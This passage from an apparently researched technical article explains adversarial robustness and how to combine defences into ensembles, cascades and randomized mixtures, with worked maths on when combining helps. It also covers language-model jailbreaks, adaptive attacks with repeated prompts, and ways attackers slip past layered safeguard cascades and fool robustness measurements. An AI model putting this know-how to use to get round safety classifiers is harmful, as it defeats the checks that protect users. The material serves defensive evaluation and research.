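# Combining adversarial defences into ensembles and searching over defence configurations

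## What combined defences are and how their robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually within a fixed limit, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard example, someone adds faint noise to a photograph of a cat, and a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) labels it "truck", although a person still sees a cat. Malware detectors and language models have the same weakness. An attacker can word a prompt so that a language model answers a request it would normally refuse, which is called a jailbreak.

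Researchers have proposed many defences, and stronger attacks have beaten most of them. One response is to use several at once. A combined defence, or ensemble, applies two or more models or protective mechanisms, called members, to the same input. The designer chooses which members to include, their order and settings, and how to combine their outputs into one answer. A complete set of these choices is called a configuration. There can be millions of configurations, so automatic search is an obvious way to choose one. The search needs a score to rank them, but a trustworthy score for robustness is unusually hard to get.

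### What the attacker may do

Take an image x with correct label y. Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to lower its loss L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the image to raise the loss. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, write the worst permitted change as

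δ* = arg max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change and ε is the largest size the attacker may use. The most common measure is the ℓ∞ norm, which looks only at the largest single entry of δ, so that no pixel value may move by more than ε. Image files usually store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move every one of those numbers up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range: a value of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, use 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger pictures of ImageNet.

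The limit on δ is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, can do and knows. Such a limit does not suit every domain. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a malware author need not keep the changes small, as long as the program still does its damage. A jailbreaker writes the whole message and has no original to stay close to, so the natural limit is the number of attempts. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, allow their attacker up to N prompts per harmful request, with the reply visible after each. The usual test with a fixed list of prompts is the case N = 1.

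A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how fast the loss rises or falls as each pixel changes slightly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box attackers into those who see the model's scores for each possible output and those who see only the final answer. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the design of the defence, but the 2019 guidelines of Carlini and colleagues allow the defender a small secret that is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying, such as a random number drawn fresh for each input.

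An attacker without gradients has another route, which is to make adversarial examples on a model of their own and hope that they transfer. How well this works depends on the two models. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured it on a CIFAR-10 network that they had protected by adversarial training, meaning that they trained it on adversarial examples made against it as training went on. Formally they sought parameters θ that solve

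min over θ of E[ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

An adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under a seven-step attack that used its own gradients. Accuracy was 64.2% when the same attack was computed on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it was computed on a copy without adversarial training. A defence tested only on examples transferred from other networks can therefore appear far more robust than it is. Transfer also limits how much combining defences can improve robustness, because a change that fools one member often fools another.

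### Robust accuracy and the standard attacks

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right when the attacker may use the best permitted change on each. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, work with its complement, the adversarial risk:

η(f) = E over (x, y) of [ max over permitted δ of P( f(x + δ) ≠ y ) ]

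The probability P covers defences with random parts. For a deterministic classifier it is simply 0 or 1.

Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Evaluators instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. A better attack may fool the network on some of those images, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Certified methods prove a lower bound, though often a very pessimistic one. Random testing can't replace either method, because a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion trials.

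The workhorse among attacks is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point within the limit and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + s · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Each step moves every pixel value by s in whichever direction raises the loss, and Proj then clips the result back inside the limit. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within a limit of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale. Increasing the number of steps to twenty lowered their network's accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%, so the accuracy measured under the same attack depends on how many steps it runs.

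Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated robustness results to PGD's fixed step size and usual loss. Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images the earlier ones failed to break. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss unaffected by the scale of the model's scores. The third searches for the smallest change that flips the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack nearly always found lower robust accuracy than originally reported, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein offer it as a minimal test for new defences, not a final one.

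Defences with random parts need one more tool. The gradient from a single run reflects one draw of the randomness, and the next draw may point elsewhere. Expectation over transformation therefore averages the gradient over n draws r₁, …, rₙ:

∇E[ f(x) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x; rᵢ)

and feeds the average to PGD. This is often enough to break a randomized defence, though not always. RobustBench leaves out randomized classifiers for that reason, and because their answer to the same input can vary between runs, so that robust accuracy itself needs a different definition.

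### Gradient masking

All the gradient-based attacks above can fail because of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless. The evaluator then records the model as robust, even though adversarial examples still exist and a different search method could find them.

The scale of a classifier's internal scores can be enough to make PGD fail. When a model gives nearly all its probability to the correct class, the gradient of the usual loss is almost zero, and computer arithmetic may round it to exactly zero. Multiplying the scores by a large constant therefore leaves PGD without a usable gradient, even though every decision stays the same. Croce and Hein did the reverse with a published CIFAR-10 model. They divided its scores by a constant, which restored the gradients without changing any decision and gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

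Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found gradient masking in seven of nine defences from a single conference. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They identify three causes of masking: operations without a usable derivative, randomness, and computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. A combined defence can unintentionally introduce all three, through a majority vote, a random choice of member and a long chain of processing steps respectively. To attack defences with the first cause, they run the defence normally but replace the operation that lacks a usable derivative with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

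The same paper lists five warning signs of gradient masking: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, attack success stays below 100% even with no limit on the change to the input, and attack success does not rise as that limit grows. A defence can show none of these signs and still mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) constructed such a defence in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

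An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. For images, this typically means using a new loss function or finding a way to bypass one weak component. For language models, Nasr and colleagues also use reinforcement learning, search over candidate prompts and human attackers, because small steps along a gradient work poorly on text. Bayoumi and colleagues tested a modest version, giving an attacking language model ten attempts instead of making one pass through a fixed list of prompts. Attack success rose by 8 to 40 percentage points across the set-ups they tried.

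### Four ways to combine members

Suppose a defence has m members, and member i uses kᵢ units of computation for each input it handles. Most designs in the literature use one of four combining rules.

| Rule | Members that run | Expected cost per input |
|---|---|---|
| Average or vote | all | k₁ + … + kₘ |
| Block if any detector fires | all | k₁ + … + kₘ |
| Stages in sequence | those the input reaches | Σ qᵢkᵢ, where qᵢ is the share of inputs reaching stage i |
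| Draw one at random | one | Σ αᵢkᵢ, where αᵢ is the chance of drawing member i |

Averaging adds up the members' scores for each class and picks the class with the highest total. Voting counts only each member's top-scoring class and ignores its confidence. Both methods are deterministic and require running every member. Dbouk and Shanbhag report a four- to fivefold computational overhead for recent robust ensembles of this kind, and observe that a single larger network with adversarial training can match them with the same amount of computation. Parallel hardware can hide the delay but doesn't reduce the total computation.

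The second rule is common around language models, where safeguards (components that filter, change or block inputs or outputs) often work as detectors. An attack gets through only if every detector misses it, but combining detectors can also raise the false alarm rate. If detector i wrongly fires on a share φᵢ of harmless inputs and the detectors err independently, the combination fires on 1 − Π(1 − φᵢ) of them. Five detectors at 1% each give 4.9%. Without independence, the rate can lie anywhere between the largest φᵢ and the sum of them all, here between 1% and 5%. A designer can compensate by making each detector fire less often, but each then misses more attacks. For a target combined rate φ across m detectors, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) gives a rate for each detector of 1 − (1 − φ)^(1/m) if they are independent, and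 φ/m if their dependence is unknown.

Defences can be arranged in sequence as a chain or a cascade. In a chain, every input passes through every step. For example, one step rewrites the prompt, the model answers, and another step checks the answer. In a cascade, a screen that uses little compute checks all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a judge that uses more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade at the AI company Anthropic whose first stage uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on roughly 10% of traffic. The first stage therefore accounts for (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 0.1), or 77%, of the total compute, which matches the share the paper reports. Because a flag at the first stage triggers a second check rather than a refusal, designers can set that stage to flag generously.

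If an early screen wrongly clears an attack, no later stage can catch it. Bayoumi and colleagues dropped such a screen from their design after it cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes how widening the margin within which the pipeline escalates a case increases computation but reduces misses. A slow stage can take up most of the processing time even when few inputs reach it. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested filters for software that connects language models to outside tools. Adding a reviewing model, which ran on a third of requests, cut throughput from 83.6 to 1.20 requests per second and left the yes-or-no flags on the 5,000 test requests unchanged.

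A randomized ensemble draws one member for each input, so it takes about as much computation as running one model. The attacker knows the probabilities αᵢ but has to choose a change to the input before the draw. This protection assumes that the attacker gets only one attempt. If an input fools the drawn member with probability one half, and the attacker can submit it ten times with a fresh draw each time, at least one attempt succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9%.

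### The search problem

Write C for the set of available configurations and A for the attack strategies that the threat model permits. Let S(c, a) be the score of configuration c against strategy a: robust accuracy for a classifier, or for a language model one minus the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. The search problem is then

maximise over c in C: min over a in A of S(c, a)

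subject to: accuracy of c on unaltered inputs ≥ r, and cost of c per input ≤ b

The first constraint prevents the search from selecting a defence that is robust but useless. For language-model safeguards, this constraint is a limit on how often they refuse harmless requests, because a safeguard that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but no use. Some searches treat accuracy and resource use as further goals and return a Pareto front, the set of configurations that cannot be improved on one goal without getting worse on another.

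A strategy in A may choose a different attack for each input, which can lower the score considerably. If two attacks each fool the classifier on a different 30% of the images, it scores 70% against either attack alone but 40% against an attacker who uses whichever works on each image.

C grows quickly. Ten available members allow 1,023 selections, or about 9.9 million if order matters, even before their settings are varied. Scoring a single configuration can require training a network and then attacking it. Sitawarin and colleagues, who tuned a defence built from 33 image transformations, had to shorten the training, use fewer images and reduce the number of attack steps to make their search feasible.

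Those shortcuts are taken in the inner minimum, which no search can compute exactly anyway. In practice, the search replaces A with a few attacks run with limited compute. A minimum over fewer attacks can only be equal or higher, so apart from sampling noise, every configuration scores at or above its true value. The size of the overestimate varies between configurations, and maximising favours those with large ones. If one configuration has a true robust accuracy of 50% but measures 52%, and another has 30% but measures 60% because it masks its gradients, the search returns the second.

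A stronger attack on the winning configuration can expose this, but somebody has to build it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already faced attacks described as adaptive, and concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". If that is right, a search loop can never include the most important test. Later work has weakened the claim. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) set two AI agents to break real defences without help, and the agents had success rates of 13% and 21%. They used models from early 2025, and current models would probably do better. Until an agent can do this reliably and cheaply for every candidate, it is more practical to run standard attacks inside the loop and save tailored attacks for the few best configurations.

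## Mathematical results on when combining helps

Suppose that two safeguards check every prompt side by side, and a harmful prompt gets through only if both miss it. The first misses a share p₁ of harmful prompts and the second a share p₂. Multiplying the two shares gives the right answer only if the misses are uncorrelated. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

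P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the misses, with a miss counted as 1 and a catch as 0. The second term is their covariance, so the formula holds exactly, however the safeguards work. If each safeguard misses 20% of prompts and ρ = 0, the pair misses 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. At ρ = 0.6, the second term adds 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096, and the pair misses 13.6%.

A correlated second safeguard still helps as long as it catches some prompts that the first misses. In the example with ρ = 0.6, 68% of the prompts that get past the first also get past the second, so adding the second cuts the miss rate from 20% to 13.6%. A designer who assumed independence would expect 4%.

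The correlation is easy to misread because it can reach 1 only when p₁ = p₂. Suppose the first safeguard misses 20% of prompts and the second 5%, and the first misses everything the second misses. The first adds nothing to the second, yet ρ is only 0.46. The share of one safeguard's misses that the other catches is easier to interpret.

The formula also requires both safeguards to receive the same prompt, which isn't the case in a chain where one step rewrites the prompt before the next receives it. Attacking each safeguard separately doesn't give the numbers the formula needs either. For example, a prompt written to evade a filter for odd-looking text will be fluent, but fluency doesn't help it evade a classifier based on the text's meaning.

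The analysis so far assumes a fixed supply of prompts. An attacker who knows both safeguards will search for prompts that beat both, and the correlation on earlier prompts may not reliably predict how hard those are to find. With image classifiers, the threat model fixes the permitted changes in advance, so one can ask exactly which changes fool which members of the ensemble. Dbouk and Shanbhag build their theory of randomized ensembles on that question.

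### Drawing one member at random

Each permitted change to an input fools some members of the ensemble and not others. A randomized ensemble draws member i with probability αᵢ, so a change's chance of success is the sum of αᵢ over the members it fools. The attacker picks the change with the largest sum.

Each of these sums is a linear function of the probabilities. The largest of several linear functions is convex and piecewise linear, so its graph is a bowl made of flat pieces. Averaging over inputs preserves both properties, so the adversarial risk η(α) has this shape too. The result holds for any classifiers, including deep networks, and for any closed and bounded set of permitted changes. Because the risk is convex, if no small adjustment to the probabilities lowers it, no large one will.

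With two members, every input falls into one of five groups.

| What the attacker can do to the input | Share of inputs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Fool either member, but never both with one change | a | max(α₁, α₂) |
| Fool both with one change | b | 1 |
| Fool only the first member | c | α₁ |
| Fool only the second member | d | α₂ |
| Fool neither | e | 0 |

The first member alone has risk η₁ = a + b + c, and the second alone has η₂ = a + b + d. Only the group with share a produces a bend in the total risk, at α₁ = α₂ = ½. On either side of the bend the risk is a straight line, so its lowest value lies at the bend or at one of the ends, where the designer uses a single member. At the bend the risk is ½(η₁ + η₂ − a). Comparing this with η₁ and η₂ gives the two-member theorem of Dbouk and Shanbhag: an equal draw beats both members if and only if

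a > |η₁ − η₂|

Suppose two members have risks η₁ = 0.50 and η₂ = 0.54, and on 10% of inputs the attacker can fool either member but not both at once. Since 0.10 exceeds the difference of 0.04, the equal draw helps, with a risk of ½(0.50 + 0.54 − 0.10) = 0.47. If the 10% shrinks to 3%, the equal draw's risk is 0.505, so using the first member alone is better. With two members, uneven odds such as 90 to 10 never beat both the equal draw and the better single member, so there is no need to tune the odds.

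With three members, at least one of ten mixtures is always optimal: any member alone, any equal pair, an equal draw from all three, or any mixture that gives one member probability ½ and the others ¼ each. The uneven mixtures make sense when one change fools the second and third members together and another fools only the first. The attacker then succeeds with probability max(α₁, α₂ + α₃), which is lowest when the first member gets half. With more members, the list grows too long to check.

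For any number of members M, sorted so that η₁ ≤ … ≤ η_M, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that

min over k of (η_k / k) ≤ η(α) ≤ η_M

The upper bound follows from convexity, because a convex function over all ways of assigning probabilities to the members reaches its maximum at a corner, where one member is always chosen. A randomized ensemble is therefore never less robust than its least robust member. If all members are about equally robust, randomizing loses almost no robustness and may add some.

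The lower bound describes the best case, in which no change fools two members at once. For members with risks 0.50, 0.54, 0.60 and 1.00, the ratios η_k / k are 0.50, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.25. No mixture of these members can have a risk below 0.20, and only an equal draw from the first three could reach that value. Adding the fourth member doesn't improve the limit. With only two members, the second cannot help if its risk is more than twice that of the first. As a rule of thumb for longer sequences, member m + 1 should have at most (1 + 1/m) times the risk of member m.

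Both bounds are the tightest possible given only the members' individual risks, but real ensembles don't come close to the lower one. On CIFAR-10, a single adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 42.0%, a risk of 0.58. Five members with that risk could in principle reach a risk of 0.58 / 5 = 0.116, or 88% robust accuracy, but five members trained with Dbouk and Shanbhag's BARRE method reached 47.4%. The researchers point to transfer, where an attack on one member also fools another, as the reason there aren't many inputs on which an attacker can fool either of two members but not both at once.

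### Finding the best probabilities

For more than three members, the same paper gives an algorithm for choosing the probabilities. It takes as input a fixed set of trained members, n training examples, an attack, a step size a and a number of rounds T.

1. Start with equal probabilities, αᵢ = 1/M.
2. Attack the current mixture on every training example. The attack has to find the change that fools members with the largest total probability.
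3. For each member i, compute gᵢ, the share of examples on which these changes fool it.
4. Estimate the mixture's risk as Σ αᵢgᵢ, and save the current probabilities if this is the lowest risk so far.
5. In round t, subtract (a/t)gᵢ from each αᵢ, then move to the nearest valid set of probabilities.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until round T, and return the saved probabilities.

Suppose two members start with a probability of 0.5 each, and the attack fools the first on 50% of examples and the second on 40%. With a step size of 0.2, step 5 lowers the probabilities to 0.40 and 0.42. These no longer add up to 1, and the nearest valid pair is 0.49 and 0.51. Members that the attack fools more often gradually lose probability.

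The vector g is a subgradient of the risk, the equivalent of a gradient for a function with sharp corners. Standard results on convex optimization then guarantee that the best risk found approaches the true minimum on the training examples as T grows. The guaranteed convergence is slow because the steps shrink as 1/t. For five members, even with the best choice of a, the published bound only ensures a risk within 0.18 of the minimum after a million rounds. The algorithm may well do better in practice, but the theorem alone doesn't justify stopping after a few dozen rounds.

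The guarantee also depends on a perfect attack in step 2. If the attack misses the worst change, g need not be a subgradient of the true risk, and the estimate in step 4 is too low. Gradient masking is especially harmful because a member that masks its gradients has a small gᵢ, so the algorithm keeps raising its probability. Dbouk and Shanbhag acknowledge that a perfect attack may not exist, but they report good results with ARC, an attack designed for randomized ensembles, when the members are differentiable and the limit is an ordinary norm.

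### Averages and votes

Averaging the members' scores offers no such protection against being worse than the worst member. Dbouk and Shanbhag show this with two classifiers in the plane. The first computes x₁ + x₂, the second computes x₁ − x₂, and each answers "class 1" if its result is at least zero. The data consist of two points that both belong to class 1:

| Point | First score | Second score | Average |
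|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| (−1, −2) | −3 | 1 | −1 |

Each member classifies one of the two points correctly, and perturbations smaller than 1/√2 can't change that. If the points are equally common, each member has a risk of 0.5, and so does any random choice between them. The average gets both points wrong even without an attack, for a risk of 1, because at each point the wrong member is more confident than the correct one. The example rules out a worst-case guarantee for averaging, but it doesn't show that averaging is a bad choice in general.

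A vote can also do much better than a random draw. Suppose an attacker can fool each of three members on every input, but no single change fools two of them. At least two members then always answer correctly, so a majority vote is always right. If one member is drawn at random instead, with equal probability, the attacker can make the ensemble fail a third of the time.

### Whether randomization beats every fixed classifier

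In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) asked whether a mixture can outperform every deterministic classifier, not only its own members. In their two-class game, the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses a change for each input. One version gives the attacker a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, for every input altered; in the other, the penalty grows with the size of the change.

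They proved that this game has no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of one classifier and one attack, at least one side would do better by switching. The best attack alters only inputs that it can push across the classifier's boundary. The defender's best reply is to relabel the region where those inputs land, but then the old attack is no longer the best one. Without the penalty for altering inputs, an equilibrium can exist in which the attacker pushes every input towards the boundary, whether or not it helps, and the defender has no better reply.

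The paper's second theorem starts from any classifier h₁ and takes h₂ to be the best classifier against the best attack on h₁. The mixture uses h₁ with a probability α greater than both λ and 1 − λ, and h₂ otherwise. The attacker's best score against this mixture, after subtracting penalties, is strictly lower than against h₁ alone. In a toy example with eight attackable points, adversarial training prevents five attacks but opens up four new ones, which leaves seven. An equal mixture leaves two of the old attacks fully effective, makes the other six work half the time, and adds three new ones that also work half the time, for an expected 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 successes.

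The second theorem depends on the attack penalty λ. An attack that fools only h₂ succeeds with probability 1 − α, which is less than λ, so it isn't worth making. As λ approaches zero, the range of allowed α narrows towards 1 and the guarantee disappears.

With two classes and an attacker who faces no penalty for changing the input, a mixture can't beat the best deterministic classifier. Let m(x) be the probability that the mixture answers "class 1". Each cut-off t between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier that answers "class 1" when m(x) > t and "class 2" otherwise. Making m as low as possible for an input from class 1, and as high as possible for an input from class 2, is the worst attack for every cut-off. Averaged over all cut-offs, the risk of these classifiers equals the risk of the mixture, so at least one of them has a risk no higher than the mixture's.

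This argument fails with three or more classes, because the attacker no longer has a single number to raise or lower. The deterministic replacement may also have to run all the members, while the mixture runs only one, and that saving in computation seems a stronger reason to randomize than the theorem.

Pinot and colleagues also trained a mixture called BAT, for which they claimed no certified accuracy. It uses an adversarially trained network with probability 0.8 and a second network, trained on attacks against the first, with probability 0.2. They measured a robust accuracy of 55% on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. But Dbouk and Shanbhag note that an attacker can fool the second network on every input. On the 58% of inputs where the attacker can also fool the first, an attack succeeds with probability at least 0.8, and on the remaining 42% with probability 0.2.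 The overall success rate is therefore at least 0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.548. The true robust accuracy is at most about 45%, and stronger attacks later broke the defence.

### Guarantees from added noise

Arithmetic of this kind can expose an impossible claim, but proving that a defence works takes a certified method. Many of these methods add random noise to the input. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, consider a classifier that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and then answers once. If the attacker's change has an ℓ2 norm (its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) of at most r, the attack can raise the average error by no more than

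2Φ(r / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With r = σ = 0.5, this is 0.38. A classifier that is 80% accurate under the noise keeps at least 42% accuracy under any such attack.

Randomized smoothing goes further and gives a guarantee for each individual input. It classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. If the top class comes up with probability at least p, where p > ½, then no change shorter than

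R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. For σ = 0.5, p = 0.8 gives a radius of 0.42 and p = 0.9 gives 0.64. Nobody knows p exactly, so the usual procedure estimates it from a sample. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p with 99.9% confidence. If that limit is ½ or less, the classifier abstains.

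Their idea is to raise p by averaging the scores of k networks before taking the most common answer. For a given image, the margin between the top class and a rival varies from one noisy copy to the next, and it also varies between networks trained from different random starting points. Averaging leaves the mean margin unchanged but multiplies each part of the variance by

(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

where ζ is the correlation between networks for that part. Ten uncorrelated networks cut the variance to a tenth. At ζ = 0.5 they cut it only to 55%, and no number of networks can bring it below 50%. In a simple model with two classes and a normally distributed margin, the radius grows as the standard deviation shrinks, so a cut to 55% makes it 1.35 times as large. This works only if the networks are right on average. If they lean towards the wrong class, averaging makes the wrong answer more stable.

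On 500 CIFAR-10 test images with σ = 0.5, combining ten networks with the same architecture raised the average certified radius by 21%, from 0.535 to 0.648, when the networks were trained with plain Gaussian noise. With SmoothAdv, a form of adversarial training adapted to smoothing, the radius rose by only 3%, from 0.707 to 0.730, and the share of images certified at radius 1 rose from 37.2% to 38.8%, a difference of eight images. Most of the improvement came from the first three to five networks.

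Taking more noisy copies is a poor substitute for an ensemble, because it narrows the uncertainty about p without changing p. For one image that Horváth and colleagues modelled in detail, an ensemble of 50 networks increased the expected radius by 191%, while giving a single network 50 times as many copies increased it by 28%.

Certifying one image with a ten-member ensemble takes around a million network runs. Horváth and colleagues reduce this number in two ways when the required radius is known beforehand. They test 100 copies first, then 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000, and stop as soon as the answer is clear, with a stricter confidence level at each stage to allow for the repeated tests. They also skip the remaining networks whenever the first five agree. Together, these made certification up to 67 times faster at radius 0.25, but only 12 times faster at radius 1.5, with no loss of certified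 accuracy. A ten-member ensemble can then take less time to certify than a single network under the standard procedure.

These guarantees use the ℓ2 norm, while most robustness benchmarks limit the change to each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so changing each by up to the usual benchmark limit of 8/255 changes the image by at most 1.74 in ℓ2 norm. The best ensemble certified 25.0% of images at a radius of 1.75, which is a valid but weak lower bound on its robustness under that benchmark limit.

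### Margins and gradients

Besides reducing variance, averaging can limit the effect of an attack. If the members' gradients point in different directions, no single small change can fully exploit every member. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proposes measuring the share of all directions that lower every member's confidence at once. For two members, this share is 50% if their gradients are identical, 25% if they are at right angles, and zero if they are opposite.

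This share can make an ensemble look safer than it is, because an attacker doesn't pick directions at random. Against two perpendicular gradients of equal length, moving halfway between them still lowers each member's confidence by 71% of the maximum. A condition from Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, takes this into account. For each wrong class, let m̄ be the average margin by which the members favour the right class, and ḡ the gradient of that average. Let β limit how fast the gradients of the members' class scores can change. The averaged classifier is robust to every change of length up to r if, for all wrong classes,

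‖ḡ‖ ≤ m̄ / r − βr

With a plus sign in front of βr, the inequality becomes a necessary condition. The reasoning uses a first-order approximation with bounded error. A change of length r lowers the margin by at most r‖ḡ‖ plus a curvature term βr², and the classifier is safe if the margin stays positive.

Diverse gradients can increase an ensemble's safe radius. If two members each have margin 1 and parallel gradients of length 2, then ‖ḡ‖ = 2 and the safe radius is 0.50, ignoring curvature. With gradients at right angles, ‖ḡ‖ falls to 1.41 and the radius rises to 0.71. A small margin can cancel this gain, so making members disagree more helps only if they stay confident in the right answer. The TRS training method is based on a related bound that links the transfer of adversarial examples between models to the models' gradients and smoothness.

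The weights in the average also matter when the members differ in quality. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) chooses them by maximising an approximation to a proved lower bound on the margin. Ensembles of three to five members weighted this way had lower ordinary error and a smaller share of images without a certificate than a single member. They also beat equally weighted ensembles, but only slightly when the members were five small networks with the same architecture, where the best weights were close to one fifth each.

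### Cascades and votes of certified models

A cascade seems an easier way to combine certified models. Each member returns a label and, if it can, a certificate that the label holds under all input changes up to size ε. The cascade returns the first certified label, or the last member's label without a certificate if no member can certify one. A certified answer from a cascade would seem to be as trustworthy as one from the member that gave it.

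Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, prove otherwise with two members and two nearby inputs, x and x′:

| Input | First member | Second member | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | dog, not certified | cat, certified | cat, certified |
| x′ | dog, certified | cat, not certified | dog, certified |

Each member's certificate is correct. To use illustrative labels, the first member predicts "dog" at both inputs and the second predicts "cat" at both. The attacker changes which member's prediction the cascade returns, without changing any member's prediction. As a result, the cascade certifies "cat" at x, but a permitted change to the input makes it return "dog".

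Their attack exploits this directly. It looks for a member that disagrees with the cascade's answer, then searches for a change that lets this member certify its label while all earlier members lose their certificates. Alternatively, it makes every earlier member lose its certificate and pushes the last one to a wrong label. They tried it on published cascades of two to seven members, including these for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10:

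| Images and limit per pixel | Best single member, certified | Cascade, claimed as certified | Cascade, correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 58.02% | 65.50% | 9.65% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |

The claimed certificates were false in all 15 cascades that Mangal and colleagues tested, but the damage varied a lot. Under attack, seven of the eight MNIST cascades had lower accuracy than their best member's certified accuracy, but none of the seven CIFAR-10 cascades did, although the paper says this almost always happened. A stronger attack might still lower the CIFAR-10 accuracies, so these results don't prove that those cascades improve on a single model.

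*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) also gives a positive result about cascades, bounding the average risk when members abstain if they can't certify an answer. The main step is that, for any permitted change to x, a member either abstains or gives the label it gives to x itself, so an attacker can get a wrong certified answer from a member only if that member is already wrong on the unaltered input. The bound adds up these ordinary errors over the members. It is consistent with the counterexample, in which the first member calls x a dog before any attack, because average risk can be low even when some inputs get false certificates.

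The same step suggests a simple repair. If all members agree on x, certified or not, no permitted change to x can produce a certified answer with a different label. The attacker can at most make the cascade lose its certificate, so a system that abstains when the answer is uncertified would be safe on that input, though the attacker could still stop it from answering.

Voting ensembles can be soundly certified under less strict requirements. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) considers two rules. If the system accepts an answer only when all members agree, one member that is provably robust and correct on an input is enough to prevent a wrong answer. Under majority voting, more than half of the members must be robust. Both conditions can badly underestimate the ensemble's real robustness. In the earlier example, no single change can fool two of the three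 members at once, so the majority vote is always right even though no member is robust by itself.

Mangal and colleagues give a more general rule for weighted votes. The ensemble may certify a label if the certified votes for it outnumber the certified votes for any other label plus all uncertified votes. An attack within the limit can change only the votes of members without a certificate, so if the label still wins when all of those votes go to the same rival, no such attack can change the outcome.

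Whether voting then helps depends on which inputs each member is robust on. Suppose three members with equal weights are each certified and correct on 50 of 100 images. If exactly two members cover each of 75 images, the vote certifies 75. If all three cover the same 50, it certifies 50. But if each member covers a separate third of a data set, the vote certifies nothing, even though each member alone would certify 33%. Mangal and colleagues found the useful partial overlap hard to achieve with voting ensembles on realistic data.

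## Training experiments: members that fail on different inputs

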